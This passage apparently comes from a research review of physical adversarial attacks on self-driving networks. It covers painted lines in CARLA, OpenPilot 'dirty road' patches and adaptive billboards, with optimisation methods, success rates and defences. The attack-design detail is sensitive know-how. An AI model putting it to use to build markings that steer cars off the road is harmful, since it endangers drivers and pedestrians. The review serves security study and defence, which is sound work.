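On the left bend, they found that a successful marking had also changed the throttle, so the car travelled further along its route in the same number of frames and the final steering sum again looked normal. A change of speed may also explain why the path deviation score did poorly there. That score compares positions frame by frame, so a car that only speeds up in its own lane can score highly without breaking any rule.

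It is less clear why the right bend was so vulnerable. To investigate, Boloor and colleagues traced the 200 strongest responses in the network's fifth convolutional layer back to the pixels that caused them. In an ordinary frame from the right bend, those pixels lay mainly along the curve of the double yellow line, and the steering command was +0.58. With two black lines on the road, the strongest responses came from those lines, and the command became −0.18. The result resembled an ordinary frame from a left bend, where the curb produced the strongest responses and the command was −0.24.

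Boloor and colleagues suggest that the network responded to the painted lines as if they were a curb and steered left to avoid it. The narrow range of rotation among the successful pairs, between 90 and 115 degrees, fits this idea. But the comparison rests on a single frame for each case, and they call the curb explanation a speculation. Someone could test it by painting lines that resemble a curb at other bends and checking whether the same responses appear.

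### Sending the car down another street

An attacker may want to misdirect a car rather than crash it. Boloor and colleagues also looked for markings that cause what they call hijacking, where the car takes the wrong turn at an intersection without hitting anything or leaving its lane.

They first drove through the intersection normally. Then they changed the command, for example from "straight" to "right", and recorded the steering during that drive as the target. Finally they restored the original command and searched for lines that brought the steering as close as possible to the target:

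$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_i \left| \theta_i(\delta) - \theta_i^{\text{target}} \right|$$

Only drives that followed the new route without an infraction counted as successes. The tests used a version of CARLA that had no four-way intersections, so they all took place at three-way junctions.

| Original route | Car turns left | Car goes straight | Car turns right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | | 23.7% | 14.3% |
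| Straight | 0% | | 14.8% |
| Right | 1.4% | 25.9% | |

These rates are low partly because the lines cannot change the command. A car told to turn right still uses the right-turn branch, so the lines have to make that branch produce the steering for another manoeuvre. Making a car turn left was the hardest. In right-hand traffic, a left turn follows a longer path across the opposing lane, so the wrong steering probably has to hold for longer and be more precise. The attacks caused infractions in all six cases, which suggests that disturbing the steering is considerably easier than controlling it.

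### Drawing the marking into recorded frames

Bayesian optimisation uses a single number from each drive. That is workable with four parameters, but Yang and colleagues wanted up to five coloured rectangles. Each rectangle has seven parameters (width, length, sideways offset, rotation and three colour values), so five rectangles have 35. Testing every combination of just two values per parameter would take about 34 billion drives. A gradient is much more informative, since one calculation shows how the steering would respond to a small change in each parameter.

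To get gradients, they drew the rectangles into frames recorded without any marking, as Wong and colleagues later did with their patches. This image compositing requires knowing where each point of the road appears in the frame and how the camera renders each colour of paint.

A homography gives the canvas's position in each camera frame. It is a 3 by 3 matrix that links two views of the same flat surface, here the camera image and a top-down view of the canvas on the road. Four matching points are enough to determine it. Yang and colleagues used 60 per frame, which they got by repeating each recorded drive 12 times with five coloured dots on the canvas.

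The researchers assumed a linear relationship between the colour of the paint and its colour in the frame. Paint of colour x, a list of red, green and blue values, appears as Cx + b, where C is a 3 by 3 matrix and b is a fixed offset. They estimated C and b from 22 drives, each with the whole canvas in a different colour, and used the same values for every frame. This model is much simpler than the graphics engine's lighting, exposure and tone mapping, and it can fit well only while the light stays roughly the same.

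The composite frame is then

$$I(n) = \Big(1 - \sum_{k} V_k(G(n))\Big)\,\tilde{I}(n) + \sum_{k} V_k(G(n))\,\big(C x_k + b\big)$$

Here n is a pixel, Ĩ(n) is its colour in the recorded frame, and G(n) is the point on the canvas that the homography maps n to. V_k is the share of that point covered by visible paint from rectangle k. It is 1 inside the rectangle, 0 outside, and between 0 and 1 at the edge. Where rectangles overlap, the later one hides the earlier one.

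### One rectangle in one frame

An invented example shows how the formula produces a gradient. Take a camera image of 200 by 88 pixels with the horizon at row 30, and suppose that the homography turns a pixel in column u and row v into these canvas coordinates:

$$x = 200 + \frac{60\,(u-100)}{v-30}, \qquad y = \frac{6000}{v-30}$$

The canvas is 400 by 400 units. A black rectangle covers it from x = 180 to 220 and from y = 100 to 300. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the asphalt has brightness 0.50 in the recorded frame. Calibration has shown that paint of brightness c appears at brightness 0.6c + 0.1, so black paint looks dark grey.

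| Pixel (column, row) | Point on the canvas | Share covered, V | Brightness in the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 60) | (200, 200) | 1 | 0.10 |
| (110, 60) | (220, 200) | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30 |
| (120, 60) | (240, 200) | 0 | 0.50 |

If the attacker makes the paint lighter by 0.1, the first pixel brightens by 0.06, the second by 0.03, and the third not at all. Standard software can calculate how brightening each pixel changes the network's steering. The attacker multiplies these two effects for each pixel and adds the products over all pixels and frames to find whether lighter paint would increase or reduce the steering error.

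Yang and colleagues approximated how a rectangle's shape affects each pixel, because a pixel may change abruptly from asphalt to paint when the rectangle moves. They divided the range of each shape parameter into steps, composited the frame at the steps on either side of the current value, and used the difference between the two images. In the example, shifting the rectangle 20 units to the right raises the brightness of the first pixel from 0.10 to 0.30, lowers the second from 0.30 to 0.10, and lowers the third from 0.50 to 0.30. Dividing each change by 20 gives the approximate slope for that pixel. The optimiser can then improve the size, place, angle and colour of all the rectangles together, without another drive.

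### Preparing for the car's correction

This search is open-loop because it uses recorded frames, and that is a serious weakness here. If the marking pushes the car to the right, the camera will soon record the road from a position that isn't in any recording, and the network will steer left to correct.

Yang and colleagues' remedy was to record the drive three times: once as the network normally drives, once with small random pushes to the left and once with small pushes to the right. To find a marking that sends the car right, they optimised it on the normal recording and the one that drifts right:

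$$\max_{\Phi}\ \sum_{t}\sum_{f} \Big[ D\big(I_f^t(\Phi)\big) - D\big(\tilde{I}_f^t\big) \Big]$$

Φ is the set of all the rectangles' parameters, D is the network's steering output for a frame, t is the recording and f is the frame. The marking has to produce extra right steering both from the normal position and after the car has begun to drift. A second optimisation, with the opposite sign, was run for left steering, and whichever marking changed the steering more was kept.

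This score is again a signed sum of steering differences, similar to the one that did not work for Boloor and colleagues. It is less likely to fail here because the recordings are fixed, so a swerve caused by the marking does not trigger a correction in later frames that would cancel it in the sum.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished markings on simulated roads at 40 places in CARLA: 16 where the car should go straight, 12 with a left bend and 12 with a right bend. The network drove in closed loop among random pedestrians and cars, ten times for each marking. They scored the drives mainly with the penalty system of a CARLA competition, which gives 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or fixed object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian.

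With five rectangles, markings optimised on the normal recording alone scored an average of 4.17 points. Adding the two drifting recordings raised this to 6.65, and using five or seven recordings gave no further gain (6.29 and 6.26). Bayesian optimisation scored 4.73 with five rectangles, so the gradient method did better only when the drifting recordings were included to account for the car correcting its course.

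### Compositing against Bayesian optimisation

The new method needed 61 runs of the simulator for each place: 36 to calibrate the position, 22 to calibrate colour and three to record the clean frames. The whole process took up to 2.5 hours. Bayesian optimisation needed 1,000 runs and took between 7 and 25 hours. The average penalties with five rectangles were as follows:

| Test | Bayesian optimisation | Compositing with gradients |
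|---|---|---|
| Clear noon, all 40 places | 4.73 | 6.65 |
| Clear noon, straight roads | 1.69 | 4.86 |
| Clear noon, left bends | 5.60 | 6.65 |
| Clear noon, right bends | 7.92 | 9.04 |
| Cloudy noon, all places | 3.56 | 5.87 |
| Rainy noon, all places | 3.81 | 5.26 |
| Clear sunset, all places | 2.67 | 4.37 |

An average of 6.65 is slightly more than the penalty for one collision with a car or wall. Random traffic caused some of these penalty points. On roads without other cars or pedestrians, the averages work out at about 4.6 for compositing and 3.4 for Bayesian optimisation. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen rectangles, so it can't show how much of the penalty any bold pattern on the road would have caused.

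The gap between the methods widened with the number of parameters. For a single black rectangle, the averages were close, at 4.25 and 3.85. As Yang and colleagues added rectangles, the penalty from compositing rose considerably, while Bayesian optimisation hardly improved.

Yang and colleagues' comparison may have put Bayesian optimisation at a disadvantage. They scored it with the same steering measure as their own method, rather than the absolute steering difference that had worked best in the earlier paper, although it was working with closed-loop drives, in which a swerve and its correction can cancel out. This would hurt it most on straight roads, where it did worst. But with one black rectangle on straight roads, the two methods scored almost the same (2.24 and 2.33), even though the cancellation should have hurt it there too. The large number of parameters is therefore probably the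 main reason for the gap, although a rerun with the absolute steering difference would settle the question.

The markings' effect depends partly on the light. Yang and colleagues recorded and calibrated everything at clear noon. The average penalty from their markings fell by about a third at clear sunset, but by only 12% under cloud. Individual markings varied more than these averages suggest. One pattern of four rectangles on a straight road sent the car sharply left at noon, in rain and at sunset, but not under cloud.

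Five coloured rectangles are more powerful than two black lines, but they look much more suspicious than the lines, which may pass for skid marks. Yang and colleagues optimised only the effect on steering, with no penalty for conspicuous colours or shapes.

### Later renderers and newer agents

Compositing treats the marking as a flat shape with a simple change of colour. In *UNDREAM*, Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025) object that such methods limit the attacker to two-dimensional approximations, and that patterns made outside the simulator often look different once the engine lights them. Their software renders each frame in Unreal Engine 5, uses a second, differentiable renderer to calculate how the pattern should change, and puts the new pattern back into the scene before the next round. However, the camera follows a scripted path, and their published tests concern object recognition.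 The method still needs something like the drifting recordings to handle a car that corrects its course.

*ALLUDE* (2026) warns that if the calculated corners of a pasted patch are off by a couple of pixels, the patch can look very different from one frame to the next, and tests on such images overestimate how well the attack works. Yang and colleagues' penalties don't have this problem, because they painted the finished markings on the simulated road before measuring them. An error in their compositing could have made the search less effective, but it could not have inflated the result. Later work has brought the same approach closer to real cars by using vehicle motion models to generate the frames a drifting car would record.

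The results are now dated. The imitation-learning network had learned from about 14 hours of driving. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that, without any attack, it completed 59% of single-turn trips in an unfamiliar town, and the reinforcement-learning network completed 12%. Boloor, Yang and their colleagues chose places where the car drove well without markings, so the infractions they recorded were not just everyday failures. But these networks sent their steering directly to the car, without the controllers and GPS-based rules that Wong and colleagues found in later CARLA agents.

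## Can a road patch defeat a production lane-centering system?

Many cars on sale have automated lane centering, which steers the car along the middle of its lane while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, tried to defeat the lane centering in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that owners can install in many ordinary cars. They designed a printed sheet that resembles a dirty road repair. In replayed drives and in a simulator, the sheet sent the car out of its lane almost every time, usually in about a second. But they never drove a car over a printed patch, so the case that the attack would work on a real road depends on several partial tests.

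### Why a brief error does nothing

OpenPilot's network processes a 512 by 256 pixel camera image twenty times a second. It predicts the left lane line, the right lane line and a path for the car, each as 192 points spaced a metre apart. It also reuses some results from the previous frame, because lane lines change little between frames. The software fits a smooth curve to each set of points, then averages the three curves to get the desired path, giving more weight to those with higher confidence scores.

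A controller then calculates the steering angle using model predictive control, which predicts how the car would move under different steering commands and picks the one that would best follow the path. The car adjusts its steering towards that angle every hundredth of a second, by at most 0.25 degrees each time.

This limit protects the car from brief errors. If a patch causes an error in the network's output for one frame, the controller may command 90 degrees of steering, but the steering can turn only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives. According to Sato and colleagues, that moves a car travelling at 45 mph at most 0.3 millimetres sideways.

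An error that lasts is far more dangerous. While the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the car's sideways movement y grows with the cube of time:

$$y \approx \frac{v^2 r}{6L}\,t^3$$

Here v is the speed, r is the rate at which the front wheels' steering angle changes, L is the distance between the axles and t is the time since the error began. Suppose the axles are 2.65 metres apart and the steering wheel turns 16 degrees for every degree at the front wheels. At 45 mph, the car moves sideways less than a millimetre in the first tenth of a second, about 9 centimetres in half a second and about 70 centimetres in a full second. The patch therefore has to mislead the network for most of a second, while the car's turn keeps changing the camera's view of the patch.

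Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car reached the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a common estimate of how long a driver takes to react to a hazard. A Toyota RAV4 that starts in the middle reaches the edge after moving 0.735 metres sideways in a 3.6-metre highway lane, or 0.285 metres in a 2.7-metre local-road lane.

### Recreating the view from a drifting car

The attack is white-box. The attacker has a copy of the victim's software and records one normal drive along the chosen road. Unlike Yang and colleagues, who also recorded drives that drifted left and right, Sato and colleagues needed only this one, because they calculated where each candidate patch would send the car and altered the recorded frames to match:

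1. Project the frame into a bird's-eye view, a flat image of the road from above in which every metre covers the same number of pixels.
2. Paste the patch at its fixed place on the road.
3. Shift and rotate the image by the difference between the drifting car's position and the recorded car's position.
4. Project the result back into the driver's view, crop it as OpenPilot would, and run the lane-centering software on it.
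5. Use the resulting steering angle to calculate the car's next position, then repeat the process with the next frame.

The fifth step uses a bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel. In its basic form, a car at position (x, y) with heading β, speed v and front-wheel angle φ moves as follows in a short time Δt:

$$x' = x + v\cos\beta\,\Delta t, \qquad y' = y + v\sin\beta\,\Delta t, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \frac{v}{L}\tan\varphi\,\Delta t$$

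Shifting and rotating the recorded image leaves gaps at its edges, where the camera never captured the road. The gaps have little effect because OpenPilot uses only a crop around the centre. In one example, the crop was still complete after the car had moved a metre sideways and turned ten degrees.

The optimiser also needs a score to improve. The steering angle would be the obvious choice, but gradients cannot easily pass through the controller that calculates it. Sato and colleagues therefore scored the shape of the desired path, which the controller tries to follow:

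$$\min_{P}\ \ s\sum_{t}\sum_{d} \rho_t'(d)\ +\ \lambda\,\lVert \Omega_t \rVert$$

P is the patch, and ρₜ′(d) is the slope of the desired path d metres ahead in frame t. The sign s is 1 or −1, depending on which way the car should go. Increasing or decreasing all the slopes bends the whole path to one side, which is why it is called the lane-bending objective. The last term penalises visible changes to the road, and λ sets its weight.

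In each round of optimisation, the software calculates how the patch pixels in every frame affect the score and projects these gradients into the bird's-eye view. It averages them, giving more weight to frames where the patch fills more of the image, then updates the patch and simulates the drive again. It also adds blur and random errors in the car's position and heading so that the patch doesn't depend on a perfectly predicted drive.

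Further rules make the pattern look like dirt. The optimiser can only add grey or white stains to an asphalt-coloured base. The stains must be darker than the lane lines, and by default they can cover no more than half of the patch. If the patch covers a real lane line, the attacker must redraw the line in the same place. The patches were still large, at 5.4 metres wide (more than a highway lane) and up to 36 metres long. A version made of eight separate sheets, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios, while six sheets succeeded in 76.3%.

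Sato and colleagues compared their method with two simpler attacks on the same area of road. The first kept the lane-bending objective but used Expectation over Transformation to optimise the patch for random views in a single frame, without calculating how the car would move. The second drew one straight white line, chosen after trying every combination of end points on a 20-centimetre grid.

| Length of patch area | Dirty Road Patch | Expectation over Transformation | Drawn white line |
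|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

Averaging over random views did slightly worse than drawing a line, which suggests that the order of the views matters a great deal. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the motion model used to design its patches was also used to simulate the test drives.

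### Replayed drives on real roads

The largest test used comma2k19, a public collection of more than 33 hours of driving in California, recorded with OpenPilot's dashcam. Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips with no car close ahead, half from highways and half from local roads. For each clip, they designed one patch to push the car left and another to push it right, for 80 scenarios in total. They tested the patches against OpenPilot v0.7.0, from December 2019.

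With the strongest penalty on visible stains, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios and took 0.903 seconds on average. With weaker penalties, it succeeded every time and took about 0.89 seconds. Both times are close to the physical minimum for leaving the lane. By the formula above, a car at 65 mph with its steering turning at the maximum rate needs about 0.8 seconds to drift 0.735 metres.

A driver who reacts only when the car starts to swerve would therefore be far too late. But drivers might see the patch earlier, so Sato and colleagues showed 100 people still images of the approach and asked whether they would take over. At 2.5 seconds before the car would leave its lane, fewer than 15% said they would for the two less visible versions, about the same as for a clean patch. Even for the dirtiest version, the share was still below 25% one second before the car would leave its lane.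 The respondents were probably trusting drivers, because the survey accepted only people who would not take over on the same road without a patch.

The test used real road images but simulated the patch and the car's drift. The frames were generated with the same method used to create the patches, so any error in that method could make the attack look better than it is. Sato and colleagues checked this by adding random errors to the car's movement. When the car was a metre from its expected position on average, 95% of attacks still succeeded. Starting the car almost at the edge of its lane reduced success to 88% at worst. This is good evidence that the patches work even when the car doesn't move exactly as predicted, but it doesn't show how a printed patch would look to a moving camera.

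### A closed-loop test in LGSVL

The LGSVL test used rendered frames instead of synthesised ones, and a full physics engine instead of the bicycle model. Sato and colleagues wrote their own software to connect LGSVL to OpenPilot. They built a highway with a concrete barrier on the left, where the car drove at 65 mph, and a local road with an oncoming truck, where it drove at 45 mph. The car started 50 or 100 metres from the patch, at one of nine positions across the lane, giving 18 starting points.

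The car hit the barrier or the truck from all 18 starting points. It first steered towards the middle of the lane, then swerved left once the patch took effect. The attack took an average of 0.97 seconds to succeed on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the patch, the car strayed less than two centimetres from its normal path. Sato and colleagues say they repeated each start ten times, which would make 180 runs per road, but their results list 100.

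This is strong evidence that the attack works despite the car's corrections, at least in simulation. But the test covered only two roads, the attack pushed the car to the left on both, and the patches were 70 metres long, almost twice the longest in the replayed drives. The test used OpenPilot v0.6.6, the hardest of three versions to fool in the replay test, where the attack succeeded in 90% of scenarios. OpenPilot controlled only the steering, a separate controller held the speed constant, and no emergency brake or human driver could intervene.

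### A paper road and a real car

To test the effects of printing and optics on the attack, Sato and colleagues built a one-twelfth-scale road from sheets of printed paper. They laid a printed patch on it, equivalent to 4.8 by 12 metres at full size, and mounted OpenPilot's dashcam on a tripod in front. The software's steering command changed from 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch to 24.5 degrees to the left with it, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted from the digital design. The leftward command stayed between 20 and 25 degrees under 12 lighting conditions, and between 23 and 26 degrees from 45 camera positions.

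The pattern therefore still worked when printed on an office printer and viewed through a real lens. Sato and colleagues think the camera's automatic exposure helped, since most of the images came out equally bright. The strongest light was 1,210 lux, roughly as bright as an overcast midday, while bright sunlight is about 90 times stronger. The camera also stood still, so this was an open-loop test of single views. A still camera gives the network the same image repeatedly, and the network's memory of earlier frames may then reinforce an error that a changing view would weaken.

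Sato and colleagues installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 28 mph along a quiet dead-end road, past cardboard boxes just outside the lane. In ten drives, they replaced the network's lane predictions with a sequence saved from the simulated attack, instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten of these drives and in none of the ten normal ones.

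The experiment tested whether the Camry's other safety features would prevent the collision. The lane-departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same false lane lines. The forward-collision warning sounded in five drives, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency brake never engaged. This shows that a real steering system would follow the false path and that the brake could not be relied on here. However, cardboard reflects radar weakly, so the brake might respond better to a truck. The saved predictions also did not change with the car's actual position, whereas a real patch's effect would.

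Together, the tests cover every step from the printed pattern to the collision, but, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge, no single test covers them all. OpenPilot would not engage in their car below 28 mph, and they had no private track where they could test a patch at that speed.

### Newer versions of OpenPilot

Patches do not transfer reliably even between old versions. Patches that Sato and colleagues designed for one of v0.5.9, v0.6.6 and v0.7.0 worked on the other two 63% of the time on average. An attacker therefore needs to know which version the victim runs, or accept a much lower chance of success.

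Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested OpenPilot v0.9.7 in MetaDrive, a simulator that OpenPilot's developer supports. They altered the network's output when the car crossed the place where a patch would lie, rather than putting a patch in the scene. The output they altered in this version was the desired curvature of the car's path, and they based the size of the change on earlier work, including Sato and colleagues' study. Without any safety features, every drive with this error ended with the car out of its lane or in a side collision.

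The researchers assumed that the patch works, so their experiment cannot show whether v0.9.7 is vulnerable to one. It does show how much other protections might help. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of the accidents, and one who reacted after a second prevented 78%. An emergency brake with its own sensor prevented 41%, although it is designed to stop frontal collisions. The car often sped up towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brake before the car had left its lane.

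These drivers did much better than Sato and colleagues would expect, probably because the artificial error pushed the car aside more slowly than their patches did. When Chen and colleagues also falsified the distance to the car ahead, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding the brake and a check on unsafe commands reduced this to about 50%, mainly because the brake had priority over the driver's steering. To find out whether the attack still works, researchers would need to optimise a new patch against a current version of the system and place it in the simulated road.

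### How much of the effect needs an adversary?

Lane detectors also make mistakes on ordinary stains, cracks and shadows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LanEvil*, built a benchmark of such cases in CARLA. It has 14 types of what they call environmental illusions, including tyre marks, road repairs, cracks, fence shadows and reflections of the sun. They designed these by hand to resemble things found on real roads, without optimising them against any network.

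They trained five lane detectors on 40,000 ordinary simulated images and tested them on scenes with and without the illusions. The illusions lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on average. Shadows reduced accuracy most (7.4 points) and road damage least (2.5 points). At the highest of five severity levels, the average loss was 19 points. In real photographs, a detector trained on real roads similarly lost 13.6 points in shadow and 7.5 points on damaged roads.

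These losses may be a poor guide to driving performance. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, compared four major types of lane detector under attack and found that the most robust one by standard accuracy scores was the least robust when they simulated the resulting drive. A detector can lose many points for errors that cancel out between the two lane lines, while a small shift of both lines in the same direction moves the whole path. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) describes an attack objective that targets such a shift directly and works for all four types. It estimates the road centre by averaging the positions of all detected lane lines, weighted by their probabilities, and pushes that estimate left or right.

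Zhang and colleagues also tested the illusions on complete driving systems. They connected OpenPilot to CARLA and ran it through eight cases, five times each, starting five to ten metres before the illusion. They used the local-road criterion of 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. They report that OpenPilot met this criterion in 92% of frames for road damage. They also report that the car ran into a wall in one case with tyre marks. Apollo, Baidu's driving system, stopped in six of eight cases.

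The 92% figure is a share of frames from just two road-damage cases, chosen from a collection designed to confuse lane detectors, whereas Sato and colleagues counted scenarios. It also uses the easier of their two criteria. It is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can add little to ordinary wear. Apollo's stops are a different kind of failure, since the car stops unnecessarily but is not steered off course. The results show that some plausible markings can mislead OpenPilot without any optimisation, but not how often this happens on ordinary roads.

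The drawn white line is a better baseline for judging what optimisation adds, because it was tested on the same roads and software as the dirty patch and judged by the same criterion. At 12 metres long, the best line worked in 2.5% of scenarios and the optimised patch in 66%. At 36 metres, the line worked in over half of the scenarios and the patch in all of them. A long, bold marking can therefore often work without optimisation, but optimisation makes the attack more reliable, allows a shorter patch and lets the attacker choose which way the car swerves. Sato and colleagues had no control condition like the random patterns on Nesti and colleagues' billboards, so part of the patch's effect may come from laying any large dirty sheet on the road.

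Training results also hint that natural and adversarial errors differ. When Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on images with adversarial noise, a standard defence against attacks, accuracy on the illusions fell by 1.5 points. Their own method, which takes regions that had distracted the network and blends them into its training images, raised accuracy by 3.8 points. They did not test this method against optimised patches.

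### Driving cautiously when the network is unsure

Sato and colleagues tried five defences that alter the camera image before the network processes it, including JPEG compression, added noise and blurring. At settings that did not disrupt normal driving, at least 99% of attacks still succeeded. Stronger settings stopped more attacks but also made the car leave its lane on roads without a patch.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, changed how the car uses the network's output and left the image alone. They had noticed that OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines drops sharply near the patch. In the original software, this drop helps the attacker because the average then depends more on the network's predicted path, which the patch also bends.

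In their version, low confidence activates a second network that estimates the uncertainty of every point on the lane lines. It predicts how much noise in the image could shift each point, which gives the data uncertainty. The software also runs the network 20 times with a random fifth of certain units switched off, and the spread of the answers gives the model uncertainty. The total is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}}$$

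The software moves each lane line inwards by its total uncertainty σ, which leaves a narrower area for the car. It then combines a cautious path through this area with OpenPilot's usual path:

$$p = (1-c)\,p_{\text{cautious}} + c\,p_{\text{usual}}$$

Here c is the confidence score. If c drops to 0.3, the cautious path gets 70% of the weight. The car also brakes and can reuse the most confident lane prediction from the previous 0.35 seconds, which may have been made before the patch took effect.

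Jiao and colleagues tested the original OpenPilot and a modified version in the LGSVL simulator, using Sato and colleagues' patches at several positions and with different amounts of staining. The original deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 metres and the modified version by 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91%. In a replayed drive on a straight highway, where the car could not slow down, the reduction was about 67%.

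A deviation of 0.4 metres keeps the car inside a highway lane, but it would take the car over the line on the 2.7-metre local road in Sato and colleagues' simulation. The patches were also optimised against the original software. An attacker who knew about the defence could add a term to the objective that keeps the confidence score high while the path bends, so the cautious mode might never start. An attacker could also design a patch that only lowers confidence, to make the car brake hard in fast traffic. Tyre marks and shadows might have the same effect. Jiao and colleagues report that the modified system drives normally on a clean highway, but they give no false alarm rate for worn or shaded roads.

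## Can a roadside billboard or screen redirect a car?

A billboard gives an attacker less of the camera image to control than a patch on the road does, because it stands beside the car's path and looks small until the car is close. A board 4 metres wide, with its centre 6 metres to the side of the car's path, would fill about 3% of the width of a 90-degree camera's image from 60 metres away, 10% from 20 metres and 20% from 10 metres. Its outer edge would begin to leave the image at 8 metres. A car travelling at 36 km/h gets from 20 metres to 8 metres in 1.2 seconds.

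Billboards also have advantages for an attacker. In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) point out that anyone can rent one, that few rules govern its appearance, and that the adversarial pattern can occupy just part of an otherwise normal advertisement. Many billboards are screens, so the picture can change as the car approaches.

### One printed picture for a whole approach

Zhou and colleagues looked for a single printed picture that would disturb the steering in every frame of the approach. They attacked four networks that turn one dashcam image into a steering angle. Three were versions of Dave, an early end-to-end design from the chip maker NVIDIA, and the other came from a public contest. The attack was white-box and used recorded drives past a billboard:

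$$\max_{\Delta}\ \sum_i L\big(f(x_i + p_i(\Delta)),\, A_i\big)$$

Here Δ is the picture, and pᵢ fits it onto the billboard in frame xᵢ. The network f computes a steering angle, and L measures how far that angle is from the normal angle Aᵢ.

A change that increases the error in one frame may reduce it in another. For each frame, the software therefore changes only the k pixels of the picture that affect the steering most. If the best value for a pixel differs between frames, it can choose the value that most increases the total error. It then pastes the new picture into all the frames and normally keeps it only if the total error has grown. Zhou and colleagues also filmed the board painted in a single colour, to measure how the light and camera changed that colour, and penalised colours that a printer can't produce.

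They first tested the method on seven scenes from public driving recordings. The original Dave network's average error exceeded 10 degrees in six of them. The most resistant network had average errors between 0.44 and 25 degrees. Its developer had trained it on images cropped to the road surface, which probably made it less sensitive to roadside objects. The size of the board in the image also affected the errors. In one scene of 80 frames, pictures optimised on the last 40 caused clearly larger errors than pictures optimised on the first 40.

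For the physical test, Zhou and colleagues put a 6-by-4-foot board beside a straight campus road. They filmed it at 10 mph from three slightly different routes, then optimised and printed the pictures. They then drove past at 20 mph and ran the original Dave network on the new video.

| Weather and intended direction | Predicted average error | Measured average error | Frames with an error above 19.8° |
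|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
| Sunny, right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

The average error went in the intended direction every time but was 23% to 68% smaller than predicted. A blank white board left the steering almost straight. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a random picture, so some of the effect may come from having any bold pattern on the board.

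Zhou and colleagues say they had no autonomous vehicle, so a person drove the car, which makes the test open-loop. It therefore can't show whether the network would have steered back after its first error. It also can't show whether the training videos from shifted routes, which resemble Yang and colleagues' drifting recordings, would have helped the picture keep working.

The 19.8-degree threshold also overstates the danger. Zhou and colleagues chose it because, by their formula, such an error moves a car at 20 mph one metre sideways in a third of a second. The formula treats the steering error as an immediate change in the car's direction of travel, but a real car turns gradually. In the bicycle model, with 2.65 metres between the axles, turning the front wheels by 19.8 degrees moves the car about 0.6 metres sideways in that time. If the angle is that of the steering wheel, as in one of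 the public datasets they used, and the steering ratio is 16 to 1, the car moves less than 4 centimetres sideways. It would need about 1.75 seconds to move a metre, so the board would have to mislead the network for much longer than a third of a second.

### A screen that follows the car's position

A screen can change its picture as a car approaches. In *Adaptive Adversarial Videos on Roadside Billboards*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) designed a screen that uses a camera to estimate the car's position and direction. The attacker chooses a path for the car, and the screen shows whichever picture should produce the steering needed at each point.

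They tested the idea in CARLA on the same type of imitation-learning network that Boloor and colleagues attacked with painted lines. The attack was white-box. For a set of camera images Cᵢ, taken from positions pᵢ, it solves

$$\min_{M}\ \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{T}\,\big| N\big(T(f_{p_i}(C_i, M))\big) - s_i \big| + R(M)$$

M is the picture on the screen, f places it in the camera image, N is the driving network and sᵢ is the steering the attacker wants. The term R penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The transformations T shift the image by up to 5%, blur the billboard, and change the brightness of the billboard and its background separately. Patel and colleagues found that the attack needed to account for changing views and light.

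The attacker does not know in advance where the car will be after the first swerve. Patel and colleagues solved this by working along the path:

1. Optimise a picture for the car's starting position.
2. Calculate where the car goes in response to it.
3. Add the new position to the set and optimise again.
4. Repeat until the pictures take the car along the chosen path.

This method includes the car's reaction in the search, which DeepBillboard left out. The tests were also closed-loop.

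In one test, a sequence of pictures on a billboard made a car driving straight ahead swerve left into the opposite lane. The sequence also worked in heavy rain with other traffic, where the car hit another car and a two-wheeler. A single picture failed in this test. In another test, a single picture alone made a car that should have turned right continue straight towards the billboard, even at dusk. A likely reason for the difference is that the billboard stays in view and appears larger as a car approaches it, but may drop out of view when a car swerves away.

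These tests show that a billboard can redirect a car in simulation, but not how often, because Patel and colleagues describe only these two manoeuvres and give no success rates. They also don't report how far off the estimate of the car's position could be before the attack failed. The network dates from 2017 and sent its commands to the car without a separate planner. A busy road poses a further problem because the screen can show only one picture at a time while several cars approach from different distances.

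A screen gives off its own light, so the glowing material that was unrealistic for Wong and colleagues' road patch would suit it well.

Later work also adapted the picture to the viewer. In *Overriding Autonomous Driving Systems Using Adaptive Adversarial Billboards* (2022), Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe an automated version of the attack, again tested in CARLA. In *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?* (2023), Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues extend the approach by optimising adaptive patches along an observer's entire path in three dimensions.

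### Hacked screens and hidden signs

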